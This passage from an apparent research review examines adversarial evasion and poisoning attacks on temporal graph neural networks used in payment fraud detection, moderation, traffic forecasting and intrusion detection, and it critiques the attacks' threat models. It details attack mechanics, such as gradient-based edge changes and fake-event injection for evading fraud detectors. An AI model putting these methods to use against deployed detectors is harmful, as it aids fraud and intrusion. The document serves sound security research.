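The fraction favours early snapshots, on the theory that early changes have longer to spread. The exponential represents how their influence gradually fades, and in practice it favours early snapshots even more. The factor $\beta(t)$ is higher when a snapshot shares many edges with the next few. The attack scales these weights to average 1 and multiplies the size of each gradient step by them.

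In the experiment, however, the changes go into the snapshots before the victim trains. Budi and Amagasa also write that the victims train on clean snapshots, so perhaps a clean model supplied the gradients and a second model then trained on the altered data. The victim also uses the altered snapshots as input when it predicts the final one, so the changes can harm its prediction through both its weights and its input.

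The fall in AUC described earlier (60.10 percent, against 9.62 percent for random changes) took 50 changes to the Radoslaw data, with EvolveGCN-O as the victim. With the same number of changes, TGA cut AUC by 19.29 percent, and TIDGA was 6.1 points ahead of TD-PGD. Since AUC cannot exceed 1, a fall of 60.10 percent leaves it below 0.4, which is worse than guessing and means the altered model ranked true links below absent ones more often than not. This is plausible for an attack that optimises directly against the true links of the final snapshot, which a real attacker would not yet know.

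Budi and Amagasa attribute the large effect to a cascade in which early changes alter EvolveGCN-O's weights, which then alter its later weights. But they also note that these weights evolve independently of the node embeddings, and the model carries nothing else forward. In the standard design, early changes could therefore do harm only through training. Yet 49.2 percent of the changes on Radoslaw fell in early snapshots, where gradients computed with fixed weights should have been zero. The implementation may differ from the standard design, in which case the result is weak evidence about EvolveGCN-O itself.

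TIDGA did worse than TD-PGD on Reddit, a larger and sparser network. With GC-LSTM as the victim and 50 changes, TIDGA cut AUC by 3.23 percent, while TD-PGD cut it by 6.48 percent. TIDGA's weights were meant to put 69.4 percent of the changes in early snapshots, but 70.2 percent ended up in late ones because the gradients there were much larger. The weighting only slowed the search in the late snapshots, where it was most productive.

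### Corrupted weights and corrupted memory in event streams

The poisoning studies on event streams also mix the effects. Even LoReTTA and HIA, which leave the test period clean, can do harm through memories left over from training. Jeon and colleagues present HIA as a poisoning attack, but they say that against TGN it aims to corrupt "historical node states".

The HIA results suggest that most of the damage does not require node memory. On Wikipedia, HIA cut MRR by 42 percent for TGN and 65 percent for JODIE, which have node memory, and by 42 percent for DySAT and 60 percent for TGAT, which do not. This comparison is rough because the models differ in other ways. TGAT also looks up past interactions directly, so fake training events may still reach its test predictions without passing through a memory.

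| Attack | Weights in the main experiment | History at prediction time |
|---|---|---|
| ShadowMerge | Clean | Altered |
| Dyn-Backdoor | Poisoned | Altered by the trigger |
| TIDGA | Poisoned | Altered |
| T-SPEAR | Poisoned | Altered |
| LoReTTA and HIA | Poisoned | Altered up to the end of training, clean afterwards |

### How to separate the effects

The four-condition experiment outlined earlier, which crosses clean and poisoned weights with clean and altered histories, would separate these effects. It takes two training runs, one on the clean log and one on the altered log. Each model then processes each log separately, starting with empty memories and keeping its weights fixed, before predicting the same true test edges. Copying memories from one model to the other would not work, because each model learns its own way of encoding the past.

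Write each score as $S$ with two subscripts, the first for the weights ($c$ for clean, $p$ for poisoned) and the second for the history ($c$ for clean, $a$ for altered). Then

$$\text{evasion} = S_{cc}-S_{ca}, \qquad \text{poisoning} = S_{cc}-S_{pc}$$

$$\text{interaction} = (S_{cc}-S_{pa}) - (S_{cc}-S_{ca}) - (S_{cc}-S_{pc})$$

Suppose that $S_{cc}$ is 80, $S_{ca}$ is 70, $S_{pc}$ is 65 and $S_{pa}$ is 60. Evasion alone lowers the score by 10 points, poisoning alone by 15, and both together by 20. The interaction is $-5$, which could mean that training on fake events made the model more robust to some of them. With an ideal backdoor, either part alone would barely lower the score, and the interaction would be large and positive.

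For an event-stream model, the researcher can split the altered history further by computing the memories from the clean log while the model looks up recent interactions in the altered one, and then doing the reverse. With both sets of weights, this makes eight conditions in total, which separate the effects of the input, the memory and the weights. The additional conditions require no more training. Lee and colleagues already had TGNs trained on clean and on altered data, so they could have measured evasion by running the clean-trained model on the altered stream.

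## Which deployed systems are exposed to attacks at inference time?

Far more people can add events to a deployed model's input than can reach its training pipeline directly. Those events may enter the training data later, but by then the operator has often labelled them, and the attacker rarely sees how they affected the new model. An evasion attacker often learns the result at once, for example by seeing whether a payment goes through.

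How exposed a system is depends on who can create its events, and how much that matters depends on what its errors cost.

| Use | Events | Who can create them | Cost of a wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment fraud | Transfers and purchases | Account holders | Stolen money leaves the platform, or an honest payment fails |
| Content moderation | Edits, posts and comments | Account holders | Abuse stays online, or an honest user gets banned |
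| Recommendation | Clicks, purchases and reviews | Users | Poor or fraudulent products gain attention at the expense of others |
| Traffic forecasting | Speed readings | Road sensors and drivers' GPS devices | Drivers meet unexpected jams or take needless detours |
| Intrusion detection | Programs starting, files opening, data crossing the network | Any program on a monitored machine, including an intruder's | An intruder stays hidden, or analysts chase false alarms |

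### Payment fraud

The best evidence of real use comes from payments. *APAN*, by Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2020), reports thousands of cases of embezzlement, fraud, money laundering and gambling every day on Alipay, the payment app run by Ant Group, where several of them worked. A transfer goes through only if it passes the anti-fraud system, so a model has milliseconds to respond. If it responds too late, the fraudster may already have withdrawn the money.

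Wang and colleagues considered the neighbour lookup in models such as TGN too slow for a live payment platform. Their model, APAN, does the lookup after it predicts, and was 8.7 times as fast as TGN on the Wikipedia data. Each account has a mailbox, a short queue of messages about recent events nearby. When a payment arrives, APAN predicts from the mailboxes of the two accounts, then sends a message about the payment to other accounts up to two steps away. A payment therefore changes the stored state of accounts that took no part in it.

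Wang and colleagues write that they tested APAN on "the actual business platform", but they withhold the business results for privacy reasons. Their published figures come from a sample of 2.8 million Alipay transfers over 14 days, 11,632 of them labeled as fraud. APAN's AUC was 83.4 percent, slightly below TGN's 84.0 percent.

A later Ant Group paper, *Real-Time Dynamic Graph Unified Learning Framework for Financial Transaction Risk Management* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2023), gives a fuller account of a temporal graph model in operation. The model is meant to detect users of a consumer credit service who fake a purchase to turn their credit into cash. It reads the recent payments and transfers around the buyer and the seller, with the time of each, and has no node memory. The paper describes the system as already in large-scale industrial use. Each day, about 300 million active buyers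 and sellers produce around a billion events, and the graph keeps each event for three days.

The whole process takes 18 milliseconds on average and 30 at worst, including the neighbour lookup that Wang and colleagues had ruled out. *BRIGHT* (2022), a paper on real-time fraud detection, reports that a typical graph prediction takes hundreds of milliseconds or even several seconds.

Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy on logged transactions. When the system was set to catch a fifth of all cash-outs on the shopping site Taobao, 84.7 percent of the transactions it flagged were real cash-outs, compared with 67.2 percent for the previous system. That setting misses four-fifths of cash-outs even when nobody attacks the model. When the system was set to catch two-fifths, only 56.8 percent of flagged transactions were real cash-outs, so a stricter system would also block many more honest customers.

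In the same system, evasion and poisoning can happen weeks apart. A transaction usually gets its label about a month after it happens, from retrospective rules and manual checks. A fake transaction could therefore distort predictions during the three days it stays in the graph, then become a training example weeks later. Online learning, which Zhou and colleagues suggest for keeping up with new kinds of fraud, would shorten this gap.

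Account holders have less direct control over the input at Weixin Pay, Tencent's payment service. *Empowering Credit Risk Detection in Weixin Pay with Billion-Scale Deep Graph Learning* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2026) describes a snapshot model whose graph connects users to "risk events", such as abnormal account activity or a suspected cash-out. The graph has billions of nodes and edges and changes daily. A user gains an edge only by triggering a risk event, so an attacker must affect what the operator's other checks record to alter the graph. The paper reports both offline and online evaluations of the model.

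Some of the graph models most clearly reported as deployed may not be temporal. *Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks for Malicious Account Detection* (2020) describes a system at Alipay that detected tens of thousands of malicious accounts a day. The paper confirms that graph models make decisions on a live payment platform, but it does not show that those decisions depend on the order and timing of events.

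European rules now require providers to settle instant euro transfers within ten seconds at any hour. Abolfadl (2026) points out in *KONTOGRAPH* that this removes both the overnight window in which banks used to run money-laundering checks and the delay that made it possible to recover money. The paper also found that a temporal graph network with node memory detected laundering much better than a conventional model that reads each transaction as a row in a table. The area under the precision-recall curve (a score close to average precision) rose from 0.005 to 0.172. If banks adopt such models, more of their decisions will depend on a history that customers help create through their own transactions.

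### Content moderation and recommendation

Researchers test TGNNs on the Wikipedia and Reddit datasets, which contain real edits and posts and labels for when a user was banned. The datasets are examples of moderation data, but they aren't evidence that either platform uses a TGNN to moderate.

Bans are hard to predict even without an attacker. The Reddit data contain 366 bans among 672,447 posts, and the best model that Wang and colleagues compared, TGN, had an AUC of 68.6 percent. The best model on the Wikipedia data, APAN, had an AUC of 89.9 percent. An attack that lowered the Reddit score by ten points would bring TGN close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, but a platform would have little reason to rely on a model that was this weak before the attack.

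Both datasets cover only the most active users and the most popular pages or forums, so they probably also leave out many accounts that an attacker would use, such as one opened for a few junk comments and then abandoned. An experiment that adds such accounts therefore tests the model on behaviour largely absent from the original data, which could make the attack look easier or harder than it would be on the full platform.

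Recommender systems are likely targets for manipulation. *Adversarial Attacks on Link Prediction Algorithms Based on Graph Neural Networks* (Lin, Ji and Li, 2020) notes that fraudsters frequently manipulate online reviews. Each review can add an edge between a customer and a product, and a recommender that predicts links may use that edge when choosing what to show other customers.

Lin and colleagues tested evasion on SEAL, which predicts a link from the small part of the graph around the two nodes. They trained the model on clean data, then let the attacker add or delete edges only around certain nodes, without changing the target link. The attack significantly reduced SEAL's performance, and the same changes also misled simpler methods, such as counting shared neighbours. But SEAL uses a static graph, so the experiment could not test how much the timing of a fake review matters, or how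 soon later reviews would outweigh it.

### Traffic forecasting

A traffic model predicts speeds from recent readings by road sensors. The nodes in its graph are usually the sensors, and the edges connect sensors that are close together or tend to behave alike. Ordinary drivers can affect a road sensor's readings only by driving past it, though some systems also use readings from GPS devices in vehicles. A 2021 paper describes how Google Maps uses graph models to estimate arrival times.

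*Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models* (Liu, Liu and Jiang, 2022) is an early study of evasion attacks on traffic forecasting models. It used speeds recorded every five minutes by 325 sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area from January to May 2017, and by 207 sensors in Los Angeles County from March to June 2012. The first 70 percent of each dataset was used for training and the last 20 percent for testing. The main model attacked, Graph WaveNet, predicts the next hour of speeds from the past hour.

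The attacker changes the readings of 10 percent of the sensors, about 32 in the Bay Area. The road graph stays fixed because Liu and colleagues treat the connections between sensors as part of the model. The perturbation budget therefore limits the number of sensors changed and the size of each change, whereas the budget for an attack on a payment network would limit the number of edges added or deleted.

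In the main experiment, the attacker knows the model and the earlier readings but not the latest readings or the future speeds. The attack has four steps:

1. Use a forecasting model to estimate the latest readings.
2. Take the model's own forecast, with a little random noise added, as a substitute for the true future speeds.
3. Compute how strongly the forecast error responds to each sensor's readings, and choose the 10 percent of sensors with the strongest response.
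4. Change the readings of those sensors in five small steps, each in the direction that increases the error.

The last step uses the update

$$X^{(i)} = \mathrm{clip}_{\varepsilon}\Big(X^{(i-1)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla \ell\big)\cdot S_t\Big)$$

where $X$ holds the sensor readings, $\nabla \ell$ is the slope of the error with respect to them, and $S_t$ is 1 for a chosen sensor and 0 for the rest. The step size $\alpha$ is 0.1, and clipping keeps each reading within $\varepsilon = 0.5$ of its starting value. This is projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard way to attack image classifiers. Liu and colleagues also tried a variant with momentum, MIM, which carries part of each step over into the next.

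On the Bay Area data, the attack raised Graph WaveNet's mean absolute error from 1.975 to 6.133, an increase of 211 percent. The abstract's figure of 67.8 percent degradation is the increase as a share of the error after the attack. On the Los Angeles data, the error rose only 25 percent, from 6.350 to 7.938, and altering random sensors did almost as much damage.

The effect also varied by model. The table shows the mean absolute error on the Bay Area data under whichever attack, PGD or MIM, increased it more.

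| Victim model | No attack | Standard attack on random sensors | Full attack on chosen sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph WaveNet | 1.98 | 5.36 | 6.13 |
| STGCN | 2.83 | 6.05 | 10.26 |
| ASTGCN | 2.36 | 5.23 | 5.29 |
| MTGNN | 2.15 | 5.77 | 16.03 |

The choice of sensors accounts for little of the damage to Graph WaveNet. When Liu and colleagues applied their own perturbation method to random sensors, the error still reached 5.90. With ordinary PGD noise, they got an error of 4.60 on the chosen sensors and 4.99 on random ones. They did not report the same breakdown for MTGNN, where the full attack had by far its largest advantage.

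Knowing the true future speeds helped the attacker only slightly, raising the error to 6.47. An attacker who did not know the model and used a surrogate raised it to 4.56, still more than double the normal error.

Liu and colleagues also derived an upper limit on how far the attack can move the model's internal vectors:

$$\lVert Z - Z' \rVert_2^2 \;\le\; (\lambda \beta C)^{2L}\, \varepsilon^2 \eta$$

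Here $Z$ and $Z'$ are the final-layer vectors without and with the attack, $\eta$ is the number of altered sensors, $L$ is the number of layers, and $C$ is the largest number of neighbours that any sensor has. $\lambda$ and $\beta$ limit how much the weights and the activation function can amplify a change. The proof bounds the change one layer at a time. Each layer combines up to $C$ neighbours, so it can multiply the squared difference by at most $(\lambda\beta C)^2$. With $\lambda\beta = 1$, four neighbours and two layers, the total factor is $4^4 = 256$. The limit is therefore loose, and an actual attack may change the vectors far less than it allows.

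The attack is less practical than the paper's title suggests. Speeds are scaled from 0 to 1, so a change of 0.5 could turn a mid-range reading into a standstill or the top speed. A simple check against nearby sensors might catch changes of that size, although Liu and colleagues call their limit imperceptible to humans. The most influential sensors can also differ from one moment to the next, so an attacker who alters 10 percent of the sensors at a time may need access to many more.

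Training on attacked examples lowered the error under a white-box attack on random sensors from 6.15 to 2.47, while raising the error on clean data only from 2.03 to 2.09. The published defence results cover the simpler attacks used for comparison, not the full attack.

Later attacks on TGNNs, such as MemFreezing, change the graph itself, which requires only ordinary user access on many platforms. To attack a traffic model, someone would have to tamper with sensors or the data they send.

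### Intrusion detection

Some intrusion detectors build a graph from a computer's audit log. The nodes are programs, files and network connections, and an edge records that one program started another, read a file or sent data. An intruder doesn't need a fake account to add events to this graph, because running a program on the machine adds them.

*TGL-APT* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses a temporal graph model to find advanced persistent threats, which are stealthy intrusions that unfold in several steps over a long period. The model learns normal behaviour from clean logs and looks for departures from it. On three datasets of staged attacks from DARPA, the US defence research agency, its F1 scores were 95.7, 90.9 and 88.9 percent. Detection took about a third less time than with KAIROS, an earlier temporal graph model.

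These scores measure how well the model finds attacks in existing recordings. The attackers staged them years before TGL-APT existed and could not have adapted to it, so the scores do not measure evasion. The scores are also not evidence that the model is in live use.

TGL-APT assumes that the audit records are reliable, meaning that intruders can add events but cannot erase traces of their actions. An intruder who controls the logging system could also delete or rewrite records, which is a much stronger attack than any an ordinary payment app user could attempt.

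### Real incidents and the limits of benchmarks

Fraud against systems that use graph models is common. Wang and colleagues mention thousands of criminal cases a day, and Zhou and colleagues expect fraudsters to keep changing their methods. But neither paper describes an attack on the model itself, in which someone computes changes to the graph to fool it.

An evasion attack could be hard to recognise. A fraudster might send a few ordinary-looking payments to make an account seem respectable, without knowing that the platform uses a graph model. If this works, it is evasion in the usual sense, but the operator sees only a missed fraud. Operators also have reasons not to disclose their failures, so the small number of public reports is weak evidence of how often evasion happens.

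A benchmark experiment can show that a particular trained model makes worse predictions when someone alters its input within a stated budget, and it can compare attacks or defences under identical conditions. It cannot measure the success rate against a live service, where the model may be one of several checks and each fake account takes time or money to set up.

The models in these experiments may also differ from the ones that companies use. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026), a survey of twelve fields, concludes that the architectures at the top of public leaderboards "are seldom the ones that reach deployment". Zhou and colleagues' system, for instance, lacks the node memory that an attack designed for TGN could corrupt.

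Live data also change. *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability* (2026) re-examines fraud detection on a widely used set of Bitcoin transactions and points out that graph patterns can become outdated after a market shutdown, a policy change or a shift in criminal methods. Benchmark attacks start from a model that works well on its test data, but a deployed model may have lost accuracy before anyone attacks it. The operator then has to distinguish an attack from ordinary change.

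Even an accurate benchmark score may be a poor guide to a live system's decisions, because the system acts only when a prediction crosses a threshold. Abolfadl converted a conventional fraud model to another software format, which changed its scores by less than one ten-millionth on average. Alerts still rose by 12 percent, because the threshold was very low, at about 0.0004, and many scores lay close to it. AUC depends only on how the model ranks cases, so a change like this might barely affect it. An attack could likewise have a small effect on a benchmark score and a large one on the alerts bank staff must handle, or the reverse.

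Operators could measure this without putting real payments at risk. Zhou and colleagues already train their model with a simulation platform that rebuilds past graphs from logged events. Operators could use the same platform to replay a day's transactions through a copy of the deployed model, once as they happened and once with fake events added, and count how many decisions change.

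## What does an evasion attacker know, and what can the attacker change?

A threat model for evasion attacks on TGNNs specifies the attacker's goal, what the attacker knows about the model and the graph, which changes the attacker may make, and the limits on those changes. Time complicates both what the attacker knows about the graph and what the attacker can change. For example, someone attacking a payment network sees only the payments made so far and cannot alter them, whereas someone attacking an image classifier has the whole image.

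Five published attacks differ widely in these parts. *Time-aware Gradient Attack on Dynamic Network Link Prediction* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced TGA. *Temporal Dynamics-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Discrete-Time Dynamic Graph Models* (Sharma, Trivedi and colleagues, 2023) introduced TD-PGD. *Reinforcement Learning-based Black-Box Evasion Attacks to Link Prediction in Dynamic Graphs* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduced an attack that later work calls SAC, after its learning algorithm, soft actor-critic. *Practicable Black-box Evasion Attacks on Link Prediction in Dynamic Graphs* (Li, Pang and Wang, 2024) introduced GSE-METP, designed to do the same job as SAC with fewer queries. The fifth attack is MemFreezing.

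### The goal

TGA hides one chosen link from the model. Chen and colleagues suggest that people could use it to keep a relationship private, so the attacker may be an ordinary user. TD-PGD also has chosen targets, but it can make the model either miss a link that will appear or predict one that won't. SAC and GSE-METP are designed to make the model mispredict as much of the next snapshot as possible, and MemFreezing is designed to lower accuracy over a long run of later predictions.

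These different goals make the headline results hard to compare. Sharma and colleagues attack 200 target links one at a time, each with its own budget, and compute a single AUC over all of them. A large drop in that AUC means many separate attacks succeeded, whereas a drop in accuracy under MemFreezing comes from one attack on the whole graph.

### Knowledge of the model

TGA, TD-PGD and MemFreezing are white-box attacks. SAC and GSE-METP need only an interface that accepts a graph history and returns the predicted links.

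Jeon and colleagues object that TGA and TD-PGD are of limited practical use because they need full access, and Chen and colleagues concede that this is true of their own method. Dai and colleagues reply that many TGNN architectures and trained models are public, and that an attacker could get private weights from an insider or build a copy of the model from its outputs (model extraction). But an attacker who knows a public architecture still doesn't have the weights that a bank has learned from its own transactions. And an insider who can copy those weights may also be able to alter the training data, and so could choose poisoning instead of evasion.

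Dai and colleagues also tested MemFreezing with surrogate models. Fifty time steps after the attack, TGN's accuracy on Wikipedia was 84 percent when the surrogate had 80 percent of the victim's training data, 75 percent when the attacker had the real weights, and 93 percent with no attack. Even this surrogate may have been unusually close to the victim. The similarity between their weights started high and fell during training to between 0.94 and 0.96. Networks with different random starting weights normally have a similarity near zero at first, so these two probably shared their starting weights, which an outsider would not know.

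### Knowledge of the graph

Many graphs are public. Anyone can read Wikipedia edits and Reddit posts, and Chen and colleagues tested TGA on transactions between 2,866 addresses on Ethereum, a public blockchain. But a bank's customer sees only their own payments. MemFreezing also requires the current node memories. An attacker who has the weights can compute these by replaying the history, but the result will be less accurate if private events are missing.

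An attacker may alter the graph some time before the model makes its prediction. Knowledge of the future can then mean knowing the events in between, which are also part of the model's input, or knowing the true outcome that the model is trying to predict.

TGA uses the events in between. It reads every input snapshot before changing any, so its changes to the earliest snapshot can depend on all the later ones. It needs no outside information about the outcome, because its loss depends only on the probability the model assigns to the target link. An attacker who wants to hide a planned transaction, for example, already knows about that transaction.

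The offline version of TD-PGD uses the later input snapshots and the true outcome for its targets. GSE-METP uses the most future information. It learns by trial and error, scoring each trial by comparing the model's prediction with the entire true next snapshot of the sequence under attack. A real attacker would not have that snapshot until after the model had made its prediction. SAC also learns from true outcomes, but only on practice sequences, and then attacks new sequences without knowing their outcomes. This is more realistic because an attacker can collect old data.

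### Why the best moment may already have passed

The bank's one-number model, with its threshold of 0.5, shows why later events matter. A fraudster's account has a memory of 0.8 at 9:00. Suspicious events with value 1 will arrive at 10:00 and 12:00, but the fraudster doesn't know this. The fraudster can add only one harmless event, with value 0, and the bank will check the account once, at a time it keeps secret.

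| Time of the harmless event | Memory if the bank checks at 11:30 | Memory if the bank checks at 14:00 |
|---|---|---|
| 9:30 | 0.70 (flagged) | 0.85 (flagged) |
| 11:00 | 0.45 (clear) | 0.725 (flagged) |
| 13:00 | 0.90 (flagged) | 0.475 (clear) |

A fraudster attacking a deployed TGNN doesn't know when the model will check them, so they can't reliably choose the best time to add a harmless event. If the check comes at 14:00, the best time is 13:00, but a fraudster who waits until then will be too late if the check comes at 11:30. They can identify the best time from the full log only after the check. A researcher with a benchmark dataset already has the whole log and can insert a fake event anywhere in it. Dai and colleagues make this argument against earlier attacks on TGNNs.

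An online attack chooses its changes as events arrive, so it does not need to know later ones, but it must be fast. MemFreezing takes about half a second per victim node on the Wikipedia data, so attacking 5 percent of the 9,227 nodes one after another takes nearly four minutes. Only about a dozen new edits would arrive in that time. On Ant Group's payment graph, more than two million events would arrive in the same four minutes, and some of the memories the attacker had used would be out of date.

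### Retroactive edits and new events

TGA, SAC, GSE-METP and offline TD-PGD all rely on retroactive edits, which change interactions the defender has already recorded. To delete a payment from last month, or add one with last month's date, an attacker would need write access to the bank's records, and with that access it might be easier to change the verdict directly.

Ordinary users can remove some things, but this rarely changes the history the model uses. Unfollowing someone removes an edge from the current and later snapshots but not from earlier ones. Refunding a payment adds a second payment. Deleting a comment may remove it from an event-stream model's list of recent interactions, but the node memory that the comment updated stays the same unless the operator replays the log.

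In their Ethereum study, Chen and colleagues suggest that a user could hide a future transaction by making the transfers that TGA recommends. But TGA may recommend adding or deleting links in months that have already ended, and users cannot backdate or delete blockchain transactions.

Chen and colleagues also tried a version of TGA that only adds links, because deleting a tie has greater social consequences. They report that this version did slightly worse. However, their figures for it are identical to those for TGA's slower search method, which can also delete links. They are also mostly as good as or better than the figures for the version it is meant to be compared with. This looks like a copying error, so it remains unclear how much the attack weakens without deletions. Even the add-only version can add links to past snapshots.

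Jeon and colleagues suggest the opposite ranking, since a defender might notice a new connection more easily than the loss of a weak one. Both rankings can be right, because one is based on the attacker's effort and the other on the risk of discovery. A budget that counts every change equally reflects neither the effort nor the risk.

Online TD-PGD edits only the current snapshot, but it computes its changes after the snapshot is complete, which still allows some hindsight. In the Radoslaw email network, a snapshot covers three weeks. On the last day, an employee could still send an extra email but could not unsend one from the first day.

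MemFreezing adds only new events, which come from fake nodes that the attacker later removes. Removing nodes is an extra ability, and it may be impossible on a payment network. The damage probably doesn't depend on it, though, because Dai and colleagues expect fake nodes to do at least as much harm if they stay in the graph.

### Limits on size, queries and visibility

The simplest limit is on the number of changes or queries. TGA may change at most 10 links. SAC changes 2 percent of the edges in each past snapshot by default. It has no query limit, and Li and colleagues say it needs millions of queries. GSE-METP is limited to 3,755 to 5,000 queries and 751 to 1,000 changes, depending on the dataset. Its change count understates the number of edits, because each change adds one edge and deletes another in all ten input snapshots, so 751 changes can mean as many as 15,020 edits.

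A total also says nothing about timing, so an attacker could spend the whole budget in one conspicuous burst. Sharma and colleagues therefore limit TD-PGD separately at each snapshot:

$$\lVert A'_t - A_t \rVert_1 \;\le\; \epsilon\, \lVert A_t - A_{t-1} \rVert_1$$

The attacker's edits to snapshot $t$ can number at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the changes that occurred naturally since the previous snapshot. If 40 edges changed naturally and $\epsilon$ is 0.1, the attacker may make up to four edits. The limit is lower when fewer edges change naturally.

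This rule keeps the attack in proportion to normal activity but does not guarantee that it goes unnoticed. Editing a snapshot can change how much it differs from both the previous snapshot and the next, so by the triangle inequality the average rate of change can grow by a factor of up to $1 + 2\epsilon$. At $\epsilon = 0.5$, the network could appear to change twice as fast as it really does, and the experiments use values of $\epsilon$ up to 0.9.

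Sharma and colleagues also tested whether the attack made node embeddings change by unusual amounts from one snapshot to the next. They found no statistically significant difference in 77 of 117 cases. But two of the three networks have only 13 snapshots, so a test on either one has only about a dozen changes to compare on each side and can easily miss a real difference.

MemFreezing does not limit when fake nodes can be added. On Wikipedia, its 5 percent budget allows about 460 of them, which all appear at once in a dataset that averages fewer than four edits a minute. Poisoning attacks can avoid such a burst by spreading fake events over the whole training period, as Pal and colleagues do with LoReTTA. An attacker on a live system can only add events from now on, so spreading them out slows the attack and gives the defender more time to react.

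The table compares the five attacks in their main experiments.

| Attack | Goal | Knowledge of the model | Knowledge of later events | Permitted changes | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TGA | Hide one link | Weights | All input snapshots | Add or delete links in any past snapshot | 10 links |
| TD-PGD, offline | Wrong predictions for chosen targets | Weights | All input snapshots and the targets' true outcomes | Add or delete the targets' edges in any past snapshot | A fraction of each snapshot's natural change |
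| TD-PGD, online | The same | Weights | No later snapshots | Add or delete the targets' edges in the current snapshot | The same |
| SAC | General damage | Predictions only | All input snapshots; true outcomes for practice sequences only | Add and delete edges in past snapshots | 2 percent of edges per snapshot |
| GSE-METP | General damage | Predictions only | All input snapshots and the true next snapshot | Add and delete edges in every past snapshot | 751 to 1,000 changes; 3,755 to 5,000 queries |
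| MemFreezing | General, lasting damage | Weights and node memories | None | Add fake nodes and events at the time of the attack | 5 percent of nodes |

### Was MemFreezing the first attack without knowledge of the future?

Dai and colleagues call MemFreezing (2025) the first attack to assume only limited knowledge of the future, but taken literally this is wrong, because at least two earlier papers also limited that knowledge. The TD-PGD paper defines an online setting in which the attacker edits each snapshot without seeing later ones and cannot revise the edits afterwards. Dai and colleagues cite it among works that give the attacker full knowledge of the graph, which describes its main experiments but not this setting. In the traffic attack of Liu, Liu and Jiang (2022), the attacker cannot see future speeds either.

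MemFreezing does face a harder version of the problem than online TD-PGD:

| | Online TD-PGD | MemFreezing |
|---|---|---|
| Later edits | At every snapshot until the prediction | None in the main experiments |
| Gap between the last edit and the prediction | One snapshot | Up to 50 time steps or more |
| Targets | Chosen in advance | Include nodes that join after the attack |
| Victim's training data | Includes snapshots later than most of the edits | Ends before the attack |

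The online TD-PGD attacker can respond to each new snapshot. The MemFreezing attacker has only a single injection, which has to work even as later events dilute its effect and nodes the attacker has never seen join the graph.

Sharma and colleagues train the victim on every snapshot except the last and then attack those same training snapshots. An attacker who edits the third of 13 snapshots therefore uses gradients from a model already trained on the fourth to the twelfth. The attacker never sees those later snapshots directly, but the weights contain information about them, and no operator could have had such a model at the time of the third snapshot. The budget for the first snapshot also reveals a little about later ones, because it equals the smallest of their budgets. MemFreezing attacks at the start of the test period, so its victim's weights contain nothing from later events.

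MemFreezing may therefore be the first attack on TGNNs to hide the future and also rule out follow-up edits.

### Can the attacker produce the computed input?

The final changes in TGA and TD-PGD are to whole edges, so each change corresponds to an interaction that either happens or doesn't. MemFreezing must also choose the features of its fake events. In the Wikipedia data, each edit comes with 172 numbers derived from its text. MemFreezing uses gradient descent to find values for these numbers that push a node's memory towards the desired state. It does not look for text that would produce those values, and such text may not exist.

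The only restriction is that each number must lie between -1 and 1. Dai and colleagues justify this range by noting that messages consist mostly of node memories, whose entries always lie within it. This gives little reason to apply the same range to the text features, which the attacker chooses. They also show that the average and spread of the numbers in each fake message fall within the range for real messages. This is a weak test, because shuffling the 172 numbers of a real edit would leave the average and spread unchanged, but the result might not match any possible text.

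An outsider also seems unable to create at least a third of MemFreezing's fake edges in the Wikipedia data, where every edge connects a user to a page. MemFreezing selects victims in groups of three, a well-connected node and two of its neighbours, so each group includes at least one user. It then links every victim to a new fake node. A fake account can edit a real page, but the fake neighbour of a real user has to be a page, and the attacker cannot make that user edit it. The problem would be smaller on a network where anyone can send a message or a payment to anyone else.

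Payments, however, give an attacker less freedom to choose features. A sender might control the amount, the time and a short note, and the amount has to be a positive number of cents. An attack that depends on 172 freely chosen numbers could be much weaker with only two or three. In a larger test on Wikipedia talk pages, where users write to one another, the real edges have no features, and Dai and colleagues set all the feature values to zero. They do not say whether the fake events also had zeros, and if they didn't, a simple filter could have caught all of them.

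### What white-box results are for

White-box experiments are meant to give an upper bound on a model's vulnerability. Let $\mathcal{B}$ be the set of altered histories that the attacker can produce. An attacker with complete knowledge and unlimited computing time could choose the most damaging member of $\mathcal{B}$. An attacker who knows less must also choose from $\mathcal{B}$, so they cannot do more damage. If a model withstands the worst case, its operator does not have to rely on keeping the weights secret.

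Experiments only approximate this bound, because an attack algorithm finds a damaging change but not necessarily the worst one. A better algorithm might do more harm. The bound also applies only to the chosen $\mathcal{B}$. For example, MemFreezing's main experiments allow one fake event per victim, but a patient attacker could send many.

Critics commonly object that these bounds overstate practical risk, because real attackers rarely have the weights, the full graph and knowledge of the future all at once. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own poisoning attack, which assumes the attacker has the complete history. MemFreezing is also less effective without the real weights, which supports the objection.

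The objection is stronger against some assumptions than others. Weights can leak, so it is prudent to assume that an attacker has them, but an outsider who has them still can't delete a payment from last month. When $\mathcal{B}$ includes retroactive edits or impossible features, the result is still an upper bound on what an outsider could achieve, but it may be a very loose one. A bank could test its model more usefully by giving the simulated attacker the weights and restricting $\mathcal{B}$ to new payments from accounts that an outsider could open, with amounts and notes that the payment form accepts.

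## How are attacks on models that read snapshots computed?

An attacker trying to mislead a snapshot model must choose which edges to change and in which snapshots. The Radoslaw email network has 167 people and 12 input snapshots, which gives about 166,000 possible single changes and more than $10^{45}$ ways to choose ten of them, far too many to try. TGA and TD-PGD, two white-box attacks that later papers still use for comparison, use the model's gradients to narrow the search. TGA changes one edge at a time, while TD-PGD adjusts fractional values for all possible changes together and converts them into whole edge changes at the end.

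Chen and colleagues posted their paper on TGA in November 2019 and published it in 2021, describing it as the first study of adversarial attacks on link prediction in dynamic networks. Sharma and colleagues published TD-PGD in August 2023, after a 2022 workshop version, *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Discrete-Time Dynamic Graph Models*.

### TGA: one edge at a time

TGA computes its changes using a snapshot model called DDNE (deep dynamic network embedding). DDNE uses a GRU to read a node's past links forwards and backwards in time, then predicts the probability of each link the node might have in the next snapshot.

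Let $p$ be the probability of the link that the attacker wants to hide, and let $i$ be one of its two ends. TGA uses the loss

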